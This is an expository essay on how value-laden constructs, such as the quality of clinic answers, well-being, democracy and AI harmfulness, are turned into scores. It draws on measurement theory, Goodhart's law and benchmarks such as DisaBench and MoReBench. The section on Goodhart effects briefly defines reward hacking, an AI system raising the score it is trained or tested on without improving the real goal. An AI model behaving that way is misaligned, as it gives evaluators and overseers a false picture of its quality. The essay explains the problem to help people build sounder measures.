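# Measuring Value Judgements and the Gaming of Indicators

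## From a judgement of value to a number

Many properties that institutions want to measure depend partly on a view of what is good, right or harmful. Hospital inspectors rate the quality of care, research councils score proposals for excellence, and companies that build AI systems grade their models' answers for honesty, fairness and harm. Unlike length and weight, these properties have no natural unit. Somebody has to decide what the property consists of, choose something observable to stand for it, and find people or machines to score it. Institutions may then use the number to decide which hospital gets more money or which version of an AI model goes on sale. Measurement theory, which grew up mainly in psychology, education and political science, studies whether people are right to trust such numbers. A separate literature, with roots in economics and the study of public programmes, examines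 what happens to the numbers once money or careers depend on them.

### An answer to a worried patient

A patient might write to a clinic's message service late in the evening to ask whether a blood test result is serious. One liver value is above the normal range, and the appointment with the doctor is nine days away. Either a nurse or a chatbot may reply, and the clinic wants to know how good the replies are.

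The quality of the answer is the *construct*, the abstract property to be measured. *CIRCLE* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI in real-world use, notes in its definition of the term that a construct cannot be observed directly. This construct is also *value-laden*, meaning that its definition depends partly on a judgement about what is good. Two doctors may agree on every medical fact in the case and still differ over whether a good answer mentions a rare cancer to someone who is already frightened.

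An *indicator* is an observable quantity that stands for the construct, e.g. the number of urgent warning symptoms the answer lists, or the share of patients who press a button marked "helpful". An indicator is a *proxy* when considered as a substitute for the clinic's actual goal. A *rubric* is a written set of criteria, usually with weights. The clinic's rubric might give up to four points for medical accuracy, three for explaining which symptoms need urgent care and three for responding to the patient's fear. A *rater* applies the rubric. Raters can be nurses, patients or AI models, and an AI rater is called a *judge model*.

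Medical schools have long worked in a similar way. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) describes the objective structured clinical examination, which dates from 1975. Candidates move through a series of stations, and at some of them an examiner marks their performance against a checklist. Medical educators also train people to portray a patient, so that every candidate hears the same medical history.

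*Reliability* is how far scores stay the same when the rater, the occasion or the sample of items changes. If a nurse gives the same answer eight points on Monday and five on Thursday, the score depends on the day. *Validity* is how far the evidence supports interpreting the scores as measurements of the construct. Peh and colleagues follow the standard modern view that validity belongs to the interpretation and use of scores, not to the test itself. Scores from the same rubric may support the claim that the clinic's answers are medically safe but not the claim that patients felt looked after.

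A measure can have high reliability and poor validity. If two raters both give extra points to long answers without noticing, they will agree closely, but their scores will partly measure length. The psychologist Samuel Messick, on whom Peh and colleagues draw, called this *construct-irrelevant variance*, meaning that scores depend on something other than the construct. The other main threat to validity he identified is *construct under-representation*, where the test leaves out part of the construct. A rubric for the patient's answer would have this problem if it scored only the medicine and ignored the fear.

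Whether unreliable scores can still be valid is more disputed. In *Measurement Validity*, the political scientists Adcock and Collier (2001) describe two positions without choosing between them. The first is that validity concerns only systematic error, so noisy scores may count as valid because they are right on average. The second is that a large random error also makes scores invalid, so reliability is necessary for validity, though not sufficient. The first position is workable for a clinic that wants the average quality of a thousand answers, but less so for a nurse whose pay depends on the score of a handful, because random errors may not cancel out across so few.

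### Four levels between the idea and the score

Adcock and Collier wrote for scholars who measure things like democracy, a word people use for several ideas. They separated four levels, from the loose idea down to the individual score. *Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) applies a variant of the scheme to generative AI and argues that evaluators of these systems face the same kind of measurement problem as social scientists.

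| Level | What it contains | The worried patient |
|---|---|---|
| Background concept | The whole range of meanings that people attach to the term | Accuracy, kindness, candour about risk, brevity, safety, cost to the clinic |
| Systematised concept | One explicit formulation, including the indicators and how they combine | An answer is good so far as it is medically correct, explains which symptoms need urgent care and responds to the patient's fear |
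| Measurement instrument | The procedures and materials for scoring | The ten-point rubric, the guidance notes, the choice and training of raters, the rule for adding points |
| Measurements | The scores themselves | Seven out of ten for Tuesday's answer, and so on for 300 answers |

Adcock and Collier call the whole third level "indicators", whereas Wallach and colleagues use the word only for the variables in the systematised concept. The second usage is closer to the definition above.

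Systematising a background concept means choosing among its meanings, and the choice can leave out something important. Wallach and colleagues give the example of text that demeans social groups. An evaluator might define it through linguistic patterns, such as equating a group with an animal or a disease. A colleague could object that these patterns miss common slurs, and disabled people could add that calling them "inspirational" should count too. In the clinic, nurses and managers who write the definition without patients could easily miss what patients mind most. Adcock and Collier warn against treating the choice as entirely free, since established usage limits what a word can plausibly mean. They also warn against claiming that the background concept allows only one's own definition.

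The papers disagree about whether this choice is a matter of validity. Adcock and Collier set aside disputes about the background concept as an important but separate issue, and ask only whether scores match the systematised concept. Wallach and colleagues examine the definition itself, including whether people contest it. The difference matters in practice for value-laden constructs because, on the narrower usage, a clinic could have a valid measurement of a definition that its patients reject.

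The rubric can drift from the definition at the next step, when the systematised concept is turned into an instrument. "Responds to the patient's fear" is hard to score, so the guidance notes may end up rewarding any expression of sympathy, even a stock opening sentence. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), a paper on the evaluation of AI agents, describes the danger as covering "only an easily measurable subset" of the construct. A total score can also hide a serious omission. With the weights above, an answer that is accurate and warm scores seven out of ten even if it never explains when to go to hospital. Peh and colleagues cite data on the same problem in medical examinations at one school, where many candidates with high overall marks had missed checklist items essential to patient safety.

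According to Wallach and colleagues, machine-learning researchers often appear to skip the systematised concept and go straight from a broad idea to an instrument. Their examples include StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests of stereotyping in language models. Both offer only high-level definitions of a stereotype, so the paid online workers who helped to build them had to rely on their own understanding, for example of whether a factually true generalisation about a group counts. This seems to be common. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 articles presenting benchmarks (standard tests) for language models at leading conferences. According to the summary in *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), more than half of the benchmarks were based on a contested definition or none, and slightly under half were presented without any argument or evidence for their construct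 validity.

Even a sound instrument can yield poor measurements. Raters tire, and they differ in *severity*, the consistent tendency to score the same work lower than others do. The choice of cases also matters. Peh and colleagues summarise research on performance tests, which has found that success on one task only weakly predicts success on another, so a dependable score needs many tasks. Three hundred answers about blood tests are weak evidence of how the service handles chest pain at midnight. Wallach and colleagues observe that sampling is traditionally left out of the four-level scheme because many social scientists start from an existing dataset. Evaluators of AI systems, however, usually have to decide which cases to collect.

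Measurements of an abstract construct are difficult to check because there is no answer key, so evaluators gather several kinds of evidence. The clinic could ask whether its scores resemble those from an already validated instrument (convergent validity), whether they differ enough from a measure of mere politeness (discriminant validity), and whether they predict something external, such as patients with dangerous symptoms seeking care in time (predictive validity). Adcock and Collier counted 37 adjectives that scholars had attached to the word "validity", and they prefer to speak of one validity with several types of evidence for it.

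### What the numbers permit

Scores come on different kinds of scale, and the kind determines which arithmetic makes sense. A *nominal* scale only sorts: the patient's message concerns a test result, a symptom or a medicine. An *ordinal* scale ranks, as in poor, fair, good and excellent, without fixing the distances between the ranks. On an *interval* scale equal differences mean the same amount throughout, as with degrees Celsius. (A *ratio* scale also has a true zero, so that a count of four symptoms is twice a count of two.)

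Rubric scores are often ordinal, yet institutions average them as though they were interval. Suppose that service A gives two good answers, while service B gives one poor and one excellent. On a scale from 1 to 4, where poor is 1, good is 3 and excellent is 4, A averages 3 and B averages 2.5. If excellent is 6 instead, the labels keep the same order, but B wins with 3.5. The ranking of the services depends on how much an excellent answer is worth compared with the harm of a poor one. People who choose the numbers are therefore making another judgement of value, even if they never state it.

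Raw agreement between raters can also mislead. Suppose that two nurses each pass 90% of answers. They would agree on about 82 answers in 100 even if each chose which answers to pass at random, so a raw figure of 82% is not evidence of shared judgement. Statisticians therefore use agreement coefficients that correct for chance. A coefficient of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the raters agree as often as they would by chance, and a negative value means they agree less often, which can happen when one of them has reversed the scale. A high coefficient is evidence only of reliability, because the two raters who favour long answers would also get one.

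### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

So far the nurses have had no reason to care about the score. Three writers made well-known statements about what changes once there is such a reason, and people often treat these statements as one law.

In the early 1970s central banks began to adopt monetary targets, and each tended to pick the measure of the money supply that had so far had the steadiest relationship with national income, and hence with inflation. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, most severely for the measures the banks had chosen. At a conference in Sydney that year, the British economist Charles Goodhart remarked that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon ...". *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) repeats this wording. Goodhart's own later account, reposted online as *Goodhart's law*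 (2018), calls the remark a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited empirical observation.

Writing in 1976 about the evaluation of social programmes, the American psychologist Donald Campbell claimed that the more an indicator counts in social decisions, the stronger the pressures to corrupt it and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". One of his examples was the police clearance rate, the proportion of crimes solved. Officers could falsify the rate by not recording a complaint until they had solved the case. They could also raise it by helping a burglar get a lighter sentence in return for confessing to other unsolved burglaries, some of which the burglar had probably not committed. This damaged the justice process as well as the figure. Campbell took this evidence seriously but described it as mostly anecdotal.

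The most familiar wording comes from *'Improving ratings'* (1997), the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's paper on the audit of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." FORRT's *Goodhart's Law*, an entry in a glossary of open research, notes that the remark concerned examination performance. Strathern was restating Keith Hoskin's version of Goodhart's law. Her sentence is easier to remember than the earlier wordings and more absolute. Goodhart described a tendency, and Campbell an effect that grows as the indicator is used more, but Strathern's wording rules out a target that still works tolerably well as a measure.

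Goodhart's claim is about damage to the indicator, while Campbell's is about damage to the activity being measured. Suppose the clinic finds in its records that better answers list more warning symptoms, and starts to pay a bonus for each symptom listed. Soon every nurse pastes in the same twelve. The length of the list no longer separates good answers from poor ones, so the regularity has collapsed, as Goodhart claimed. The frightened patient also has to read twelve alarming symptoms when only two are relevant, so the answers are worse than they were before anyone measured them, which is Campbell's point.

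The first kind of damage can occur without the second. In Hennessy and Goodhart's mathematical model, a statistician learns from honest past data to predict an outcome, and people then spend effort altering the data about themselves. If the statistician ignores this, the predictions are biased. The effort is wasted, because the outcome still depends on people's true characteristics and doesn't change.

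### Three separate failures

A score for the answer to the patient can therefore mislead for different reasons, and fixing one problem may not fix another. The clinic's rubric may measure the wrong thing, rewarding sympathetic phrases instead of a response to the patient's fear. More training would then only make the raters apply a flawed rubric more consistently. Raters may also disagree because of noise or because some are stricter than others, which training and statistical correction can reduce. But they may also hold different views on how much to tell a frightened person at night, and a clearer rubric can settle that only by adopting one of those views.

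In the remaining case, behaviour changes in response to the measure. *Gaming* means raising an indicator in ways that do not improve the construct, or that harm it. When an AI system does this to the score it is trained or tested on, researchers call it *reward hacking*. A *Goodhart effect* is the weakening of the link between indicator and goal once somebody selects on the indicator or rewards it. A rubric can pass every check on last year's messages and still fail in this way, because the nurses who answered those messages had no reason to write answers that would score well on it.

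## Which value-laden constructs can be measured

Some value-laden constructs are much easier to measure than others. Raters tend to agree that telling a blind person to touch a hot pan is harmful, but they agree far less about whether a kindly worded answer is patronising. Both are value judgements, so the presence of values alone cannot explain the difference. Philosophers of science have asked whether such constructs belong in science, and measurement theorists have asked what makes a number a measurement.

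### Thick concepts and mixed claims

Philosophers call a concept *thick* if it both describes and evaluates. "Kindness" is thick, whereas "good" is thin, because it praises a thing while giving little idea of what the thing is like. In *Democratising Measurement*, Alexandrova and Fabian adopt the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson's definition, which has three conditions. People apply a thick concept on the basis of facts, they draw conclusions from it about what ought to be done, and their interests and values determine which cases fall under it. Well-being meets all three. Parents watch a child's behaviour to see whether the child is well, act on what they conclude, and rely throughout on some view of what is good for children.

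Alexandrova, in *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, calls an empirical generalisation that uses a thick concept a *mixed claim*. This is a hypothesis about a causal or statistical relation in which the definition of at least one variable presupposes a moral, prudential, political or aesthetic judgement. ("Prudential" here refers to what is good for the person concerned.) In "Unemployment harms well-being", both variables depend on such a judgement. Whoever counts the unemployed has to decide who is out of work involuntarily, e.g. whether to include someone who turned down a badly paid job. Whoever measures well-being has to choose a definition, and psychologists use three: a favourable balance of positive over negative emotions, satisfaction with one's life, and flourishing, which covers things like competence, relationships and a sense of meaning. A man who loses his job might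 recover his spirits within a year and still lack any sense of achievement, so whether the claim is true of him would depend on the definition used.

Values also enter science in more familiar ways, by influencing which topics researchers study, how they may treat their subjects, and how much evidence regulators want before they warn that a drug causes heart attacks. Alexandrova argues that mixed claims are different, because the value judgement is part of what the variable means. A claim about well-being would still contain a value judgement if scientists removed all these other influences.

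### Restating the claim as a conditional

One response is to remove the value judgement from the claim. In 1961 the philosopher Ernest Nagel distinguished between appraising something against an ideal and estimating how far it has the features that the ideal describes. A vet who calls an animal anaemic may mean that it is in poor condition, or may only be reporting that it meets an agreed definition. Nagel's distinction suggests making claims about well-being conditional. A scientist can assert that "if well-being is life satisfaction, then unemployment harms well-being" without believing that well-being is life satisfaction.

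Alexandrova objects that somebody still has to choose what follows the "if". Scientists could borrow the definition used by the community they study, but members of a community disagree, and any rule for settling their disagreement is itself a value judgement. They could test every definition, but there are too many, including well-being as knowledge of God. Or they could leave the choice to philosophers and elected politicians. She objects to this last proposal mainly because it wastes what scientists know. Developmental psychologists consider attachment crucial to a child's well-being partly because they have seen what happens to orphans in institutions.

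Peters (2020), in *Values in science*, answers each point. Scientists can use the majority's definition, or report how many people hold each one. They can also pick a definition because nobody has studied it yet. Dividing the labour need not waste what psychologists know about orphans, because philosophers and politicians who ignored that knowledge would be doing their own job badly. Peters also doubts that mixed claims are a special case, because defining well-being as life satisfaction directs attention to one phenomenon and away from another, as any value that sets a research agenda does.

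Alexandrova and Peters are closer on scientific practice than this suggests, since both want definitions stated openly. Alexandrova warns of *inattention*, where scientists do not notice the value judgement they are making, and *imposition*, where they build in a view of well-being that the people studied have good reason to reject. Peters thinks that stating findings in conditional form guards against both. It is a good remedy for inattention, provided that the "if" is kept in the press release. It seems weaker against imposition, because a ministry that funds whatever raises life satisfaction has adopted that definition of well-being for everybody, however carefully the researchers worded their findings. Peters accepts that research built on an obscure theory of well-being could deserve moral criticism, but denies that it would be any less objective. Peters may be right about objectivity,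 but that does not help the people affected by the ministry's choice.

### Giving those affected a say

Alexandrova and Fabian see three ways for researchers to handle a thick concept. Researchers can turn it into a technical term and drop the evaluation, make the value judgement themselves and defend it, or settle the judgement through a legitimate political process. Alexandrova and Fabian favour the political process, at least where the measure will inform public policy, because officials may use the measure to change how people live.

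Some economists believe they have already met this demand. Clark and colleagues, whom Alexandrova and Fabian quote, call life satisfaction a democratic measure because respondents judge their lives by whatever matters to them. Alexandrova and Fabian reply that nobody asked the respondents whether life satisfaction fairly represents their view of well-being, or whether a scale from 1 to 10 captures it. They propose *co-production*, in which researchers and the people affected develop the measure together, within the technical limits of a usable instrument. They tried this with Turn2us, a British anti-poverty charity, to work out a concept of "thriving". They offer the case as proof that co-production is feasible, not that it produces better measures. A definition fitted to one charity's clients could also be hard to use for comparisons with other groups. For the clinic in the earlier example,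 co-production would mean that patients help write the definition of a good answer, instead of only pressing a button marked "helpful" afterwards.

### What makes a number a measurement

People can agree on a definition without being able to measure what it defines. *Measuring Constructs* (Hoyle, Borsboom and Tay, 2025) traces the long dispute over what measurement is to different views of what science is for.

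On the *representational* theory, numbers must reflect relations that people can observe without using numbers. If two rods laid end to end are as long as a third, the numbers assigned to the first two should add up to the number assigned to the third. A ranking requires only that case a get at least as high a number as case b exactly when a ranks at least as high as b. For a finite set of cases, this is possible only if people can compare any two of them and the comparisons never run in a circle. A *representation theorem* gives the conditions the observed relations must satisfy. A *uniqueness theorem* identifies the changes to the numbers that leave the representation intact, which determine the type of scale. Hoyle and colleagues point out that social psychologists can seldom meet these conditions. They usually cannot establish that two people hold an attitude equally strongly until they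 have given both of them a score.

In *Quantitative science and the definition of measurement in psychology* (1997), the Australian psychologist Joel Michell divides measurement into a scientific task, showing that an attribute is quantitative, and an instrumental task, constructing procedures to estimate its magnitude. He argues that psychologists skipped the scientific task, helped by S. S. Stevens's 1946 definition of measurement as "the assignment of numerals to objects or events according to ...", which any scoring procedure satisfies. In *Is Psychometrics Pathological Science?* (2008), Michell called the field pathological because it accepts its central hypothesis, that psychological attributes are quantitative, without testing it and without noticing that it has failed to do so.

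Borsboom and Mellenbergh, in *Why Psychometrics is not Pathological* (2004), had replied to an earlier version of the charge. They conceded that it applies to older test theory but found it largely irrelevant to *item response models*, in which the probability of each answer depends on the person's level of an attribute and the properties of the question. According to Michell, they believe that checking whether such a model fits the data also tests the assumption that the attribute is quantitative. He is unpersuaded, because test builders typically discard questions that fit badly, and with enough effort they can find questions to fit almost any model. This seems a fair objection to tests built that way. But Michell is objecting to claims about quantity, and he notes that an ordering is enough for many purposes. A clinic may be entitled to rank one answer above another even if it can't justify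 scoring it two points higher.

In *The Concept of Validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) argue that a test is valid for an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores, as heat moves the mercury in a thermometer. This is a demanding standard for quality of care, which exists partly because people value certain things. It is also lenient in one respect, since a test could meet it and still be useless for measuring if noise swamped the effect of the attribute, as the assessment researcher Paul Newton remarks in *The importance of ideas*.

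A third group evaluates how scores are interpreted and used. Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, proposes writing out the whole argument from responses to decisions, including its assumptions, and then checking how plausible each step is. For the clinic, the argument might run from the rubric score to the quality of the sampled answers, then to the quality of all answers, and finally to a decision about which service to keep. Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), also evaluates the social consequences of using the scores. Critics say this approach makes validity too dependent on current belief. Borsboom, Cramer and Kievit give the example of phlogiston, a substance that chemists once thought burning objects released. If validity depends on how well the evidence supports an interpretation, measurements of phlogiston were valid until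 the theory collapsed.

Kane's approach is probably the most workable for value-laden constructs because it does not require the construct to exist independently of anyone's judgement. Borsboom's question about what produces the scores is still worth asking at every step of the argument.

### Five questions to ask of a construct

Although these theories conflict, someone who has to decide whether to score a construct can take a practical question from each of them:

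1. Can its advocates state the definition, including what it leaves out?
2. Can people put cases in order?
3. Can independent raters apply the definition and reach similar scores?
4. Do the scores relate to other variables as the definition predicts?
5. Does the same score mean the same thing in different groups?

Messick calls the last of these a "persistent and perennial empirical question". For instance, a mathematics test that requires fluent reading will understate what poor readers know about mathematics.

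A "no" usually limits what people can claim without ruling out measurement altogether. If they cannot rank cases, they may still be able to sort them into types or describe them on several dimensions. If scores mean different things in different groups, comparisons within a group may still be valid.

### Well-being: easier for a group than for a person

The first two questions are hard to answer for overall well-being. In *Is Well-being a Number?*, Alexandrova sets out an argument for scepticism. Well-being includes several goods, such as health, friendship and achievement, and how much of each a person needs depends on their history and identity. She compares it to a stew, where more of one ingredient doesn't necessarily improve the dish. But existing measures combine these goods by the same rule for everyone.

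Alexandrova accepts this argument for the overall well-being of an individual, but not for the well-being of a kind of person in a particular situation. Her example is unaccompanied refugee children in Europe. They differ, but by and large they all need safety, sustenance and care, and a child who lacks these is measurably badly off. A reader objected that several measurable dimensions do not add up to a single ordered quantity, just as a box has a height and a width but no single "size". Alexandrova replied that a narrow enough context supplies non-arbitrary rules for combining the dimensions. It is not obvious that this works in every case. A child who has neither food nor safety is plainly worse off than one who has both, but it is still difficult to compare a hungry child in a safe place with a well-fed child in danger.

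On the fourth question, Alexandrova criticises researchers for testing well-being questionnaires mostly against similar questionnaires or easily observed behaviour. If two questionnaires share a mistaken idea of well-being, their agreement is poor evidence that either is valid. The definition of well-being used in a study also limits what it can find. Researchers who define well-being as life satisfaction cannot use a survey of it to identify people who are doing well but complain constantly. If complaining is more customary in one country than another, the same average score may reflect different levels of well-being in each.

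### Democracy: thousands of experts and a split definition

Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), based at the University of Gothenburg, is one of the largest projects to measure a contested political concept, with contributions from more than 5,000 country experts. In *V-Dem Methodology v16*, Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that there is no consensus on what democracy means beyond a vague notion of rule by the people. They distinguish seven principles and publish a separate index for each of five: electoral, liberal, participatory, deliberative and egalitarian democracy. The other two, which concern majority rule and the inclusion of political minorities, have "proven impossible" for them to measure fully, so they offer indices of only some aspects. Users can therefore choose the index that matches their own idea of democracy.

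Research assistants can look up some facts, but many questions need judgement. Pemstein, Marquardt and colleagues (2026), in *The V–Dem Measurement Model*, describe one such question, about freedom from political killings, which experts answer on a scale from 0 (systematic killings, typically approved by top leaders) to 4 (none). About five experts independently rate each country each year. The model assumes that each expert perceives the true level with some error, then uses personal thresholds to convert that perception into a category. Suppose the true level is 0.4 on the underlying scale and two experts both perceive it correctly. If one puts the border between "somewhat respected" and "mostly respected" at 0.3 and the other puts it at 0.6, they will give different answers. The model estimates these thresholds, along with each expert's typical error, and adjusts for them. The adjustment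 is harder to make across countries because most experts rate only one.

The electoral index combines five components, each running from 0 to 1: elected officials (o), clean elections (c), freedom of association (a), suffrage (s) and freedom of expression (x).

Index = ½ (o × c × a × s × x) + ½ (o/8 + c/4 + a/4 + s/8 + x/4)

The product treats every component as necessary, while the weighted sum lets strength in one make up for weakness in another. A country with 0.9 on every component scores about 0.75. If nobody may vote but the other components stay at 0.9, the product is zero and the score falls to about 0.39. Coppedge and colleagues found correlations of 0.94 to 0.99 between this formula and several alternatives, so countries' relative standing depends little on the choice of formula, though average scores do shift. These correlations don't show that the experts are right, because every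 version uses the same ratings.

Those ratings are also hard for outsiders to check because, as the political scientist Seraphine Maerz points out, the experts do not record the factual basis for their scores. V-Dem is confident that two scores differ by more than measurement error when their confidence intervals do not overlap, and it warns on its *Download the data* page against comparing absolute index values from different editions of the dataset. Despite these limits, democracy does fairly well on the five questions, mainly because V-Dem gave up on measuring all of it with one number.

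### Physical harm, pity and dignity in one benchmark

A test of how language models treat disabled people gives the clearest evidence that measurability varies within a single domain. In *DisaBench*, Kim, Tanase and Mallon (2026), all at Microsoft, used workshops with more than 100 people with disabilities to define twelve categories of harm. Contributors with disabilities could in effect veto any category they did not find meaningful. The team then put 175 prompts to three models. Four raters with lived experience of disability labelled the 525 responses as harmful or safe, with two raters per response.

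The two raters disagreed on 27% of the responses. Cohen's kappa, an agreement coefficient that corrects for chance, averaged 0.31. Agreement was highest for physical harm and stereotyping, and lowest for pity, which includes glorifying disabled people (0.09), and erasure, which means ignoring a disability where it is relevant (0.18). Kim and colleagues argue that disabled people really do disagree about these two harms, and that vague guidelines are not to blame because the same rubric produced agreement elsewhere. Such disagreement is plausible, but the rubric could still be precise about physical harm and vague about pity. With only 33 responses to 11 prompts about pity and 30 responses to 10 prompts about erasure, a few changed labels could also change kappa considerably. Kim and colleagues themselves treat several of their findings as directional.

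The raters also scored the prompts for harmfulness from 1 to 5. Their median scores ranged from 2 to 4, so some raters were much more severe than others, but they ranked the twelve categories almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.99. In terms of the five questions, they agreed on the ordering but not on the scale. But the ordering is of whole categories, and averaging over ten or more prompts can hide disagreement about individual prompts. For example, the erasure prompts had an average harm rating of 4.55, among the highest of any category, yet the raters seldom agreed on which responses showed erasure.

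Physical harm does well on the test because its definition, instructions that are unsafe for someone with the stated disability, is easy to apply and can be checked against facts outside the raters' opinions. For example, touching a hot pan burns people regardless of what raters think of the advice. Grading the severity of the harm was harder than identifying it, and raters agreed only moderately on severity across all the prompts.

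Dignity is a much weaker candidate for measurement. Alexandrova lists dignity at work among the topics that presuppose ethical and political values. People who share a definition of dignity may still apply it differently. For example, one person may take an offer of help as respect and another as pity. DisaBench has no category for dignity, and its nearest categories are dehumanisation (language that reduces people to objects or burdens) and denial of human rights. Raters disputed a third of the responses in the rights category, only somewhat more than the average for the whole benchmark. An institution could reasonably count specific violations, such as a response arguing that blind people should not vote. But a low count would show only that those violations were rare, and a service can avoid all of them and still fail to treat people with dignity.

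It is unclear whether such scores mean the same thing across groups. Each rater tended to give the highest ratings to categories close to their own disability, which is hard to reconcile with the near-identical rankings. The fifth person, who settled disputed labels, had expertise in testing AI systems but no lived experience of disability, and flagged fewer of the subtle harms.

### How AI benchmarks define what they score

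DisaBench is unusual in reporting agreement for each category. *Measuring what Matters*, which counted how many benchmarks had a contested definition or none, found that ordinary practice up to 2024 was looser. Contested definitions were common in tests of *alignment* (broadly, whether a model behaves as people intend), which often targeted something like "harmlessness".

The evidence that articles offered for construct validity could be slight, because the reviewers also counted authors' suggestions that their design better captured what users wanted. About 35% of the articles compared their results with those of similar benchmarks. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing models, so readers of the rest could not easily tell a real difference from noise.

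These percentages themselves measure a partly value-laden construct. Bean and colleagues had 46 of the articles reviewed twice, and the two expert readings agreed with a mean kappa of 0.52 across the review's categorical questions. This agreement is better than the average in DisaBench but far from perfect, so small differences between the percentages mean little.

When a construct has no accepted definition, the reviewers recommend stating what it excludes (for example, reasoning excludes repeating a memorised answer) and scoring its components separately. A harmlessness benchmark that followed this advice would report separate scores for physical danger, stereotyping and pity, and its users could see that raters agreed much less about pity than about danger.

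## Turning a value into a scoring rubric

A benchmark that scores physical danger, stereotyping and pity separately still needs written criteria for each, and people who share a definition can write very different criteria from it. Much of the judgement in a rubric lies in small decisions about how to word the criteria, how to weight them and what to leave out. A well-documented example is *MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a test of moral reasoning in language models, whose rubrics other researchers have since re-examined.

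### From a definition to separate criteria

The definition has to be detailed enough for somebody to disagree with it. Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari (2025), in *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI*, split unfairness into three parts: the harm or benefit that people receive, the *morally decisive* factors that can justify treating them differently, and the *morally arbitrary* factors that cannot. On their definition a system is fair if people who are alike in the decisive factors face the same distribution of harm or benefit, whatever their arbitrary factors:

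F(b | s, d) = F(b | s′, d)

Here b is the harm or benefit, d is the level of the decisive factors, and s and s′ are any two sets of arbitrary factors. For the clinic that answers patients' messages, d might be the urgency of the symptoms and s the patient's first language. Equal average quality would not be enough, because the distributions could still differ. For example, Polish speakers might always get middling answers, while English speakers with the same symptoms got excellent and dangerous ones in equal number.

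The definition also shows where people are likely to disagree. Age may be a decisive factor because it changes the medical risk, but it is arbitrary if staff are simply more abrupt with old people. Truong and colleagues leave such choices open and suggest discussing them with domain experts and the affected communities.

The next step is to split the definition into criteria that a rater can judge one at a time. The instructions for MoReBench call this atomicity. Reviewers had to divide a criterion like "identifies the problem and suggests a solution" in two, because a rater would otherwise have to guess how to score an answer that does only one of the two. They also had to merge duplicates, because two criteria for the same thing double its weight, whether or not anyone intended that.

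Some criteria describe things that should be absent. For example, a good reply to the worried patient does not name cancer as the likely cause based on one raised liver value. These faults need separate criteria because an answer can contain everything it should and still do harm. Chiu and colleagues give such criteria negative weights. On their scale, +3 marks something without which the answer is fundamentally flawed, +2 a key feature of a strong answer and +1 a nice extra, while −1 marks a minor weakness, −2 a significant error and −3 an error that makes the answer harmful or invalidates its reasoning. These definitions help different people assign weights in the same way, but they don't settle whether a particular set of weights can be justified.

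### Levels, anchors and overall grades

Raters using MoReBench answer only yes or no to each criterion. Where a quality comes in degrees, rubric writers can describe several levels and attach to each an *anchor*, an example that deserves exactly that score. For "explains which symptoms need urgent care", the clinic might write:

| Points | Description | Anchor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Names no symptoms | "Keep an eye on how you feel." |
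| 1 | Names relevant symptoms but not what to do about them | "Watch for yellowing of the skin or eyes." |
| 2 | Names relevant symptoms and says where to go and how soon | "If your skin or eyes turn yellow and you feel confused, go to the emergency department straight away." |

Anchors settle cases that the descriptions leave open and are useful later for training raters. They can also mislead raters into marking down good answers that don't resemble the example.

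An *analytic* rubric scores each criterion separately and then combines the scores. With a *holistic* rubric, the rater reads the whole answer and gives it one grade, guided by a description of each level. A holistic grade can reflect how the parts of an answer interact. For example, a rater can fail an accurate, kind reply that never says when to go to hospital, even though it earned seven out of ten when the clinic added up points. But a single grade does not show the clinic what to fix, and two raters may both write "good" for different reasons. Analytic scoring shows where an answer lost marks and gives a judge model one narrow question at a time, but it ignores any quality missing from the list. For value-laden constructs, the analytic form is probably the better default, because outsiders can dispute a written criterion more easily than a rater's overall impression.

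Before serious use, the rubric's writers pilot it on a small batch of answers and revise any criteria that almost every answer passes or that raters interpret differently. It helps to include work of known quality, since scores should rise with quality. Chiu and colleagues had six experts write arguments of about 500 words on 30 dilemmas, at the levels of an average middle-school pupil, a college student and a trained philosopher. Scores differed significantly between the levels.

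Five other experts then wrote high-quality arguments for the opposite conclusions. The two sets averaged 0.53 and 0.55, a statistically insignificant difference, which Chiu and colleagues take as evidence that the rubrics do not favour one conclusion. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the first group's conclusions were assigned at random, so a rubric that favoured one side in every dilemma would still have helped both groups about equally. Comparing the two arguments within each dilemma would have tested this better.

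### The weighted score

The rule for combining the criteria is:

Score = (weights of positive criteria met + absolute weights of negative criteria avoided) ÷ (sum of all absolute weights)

Suppose the clinic gives +3 for explaining which symptoms need urgent care, +2 for responding to the patient's fear and −2 for naming cancer as the likely cause. The absolute weights add up to 7. A reply that meets the first criterion, misses the second and avoids the third scores (3 + 2) ÷ 7, or 5/7. An empty reply still scores 2/7 because it doesn't name cancer as the likely cause.

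HealthBench, a test of medical answers, instead subtracts the weights of any faults from the weights of the positive criteria met, then divides by the total weight of all the positive criteria.

| Reply | Weighted score | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Meets the first, misses the second, avoids the fault | 5/7 ≈ 0.71 | 3/5 = 0.60 |
| Empty | 2/7 ≈ 0.29 | 0/5 = 0 |
| Meets neither, commits the fault | 0/7 = 0 | −2/5 = −0.40 |

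HealthBench raises negative scores to zero, and Chiu and colleagues object that this can give an empty answer and a harmful one the same score. Their own rule, used in MoReBench, gives the two different scores, but only an answer that does everything wrong gets zero, so a score of 0.6 is not twice as good as one of 0.3. Fewer than one in ten MoReBench criteria are negative, and the published frequencies of the weights imply that an empty answer would earn about 10% of the marks.

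### A thousand dilemmas and 23,018 criteria

MoReBench contains 1,000 dilemmas, drawn from two existing datasets and from the ethics literature, debate cases and case studies. In 59%, an AI system advises a person, and in the rest it must act on its own. In one dilemma, the leader of a Himalayan expedition must decide whether to push on towards the summit to collect medical data when a team member shows early signs of altitude sickness.

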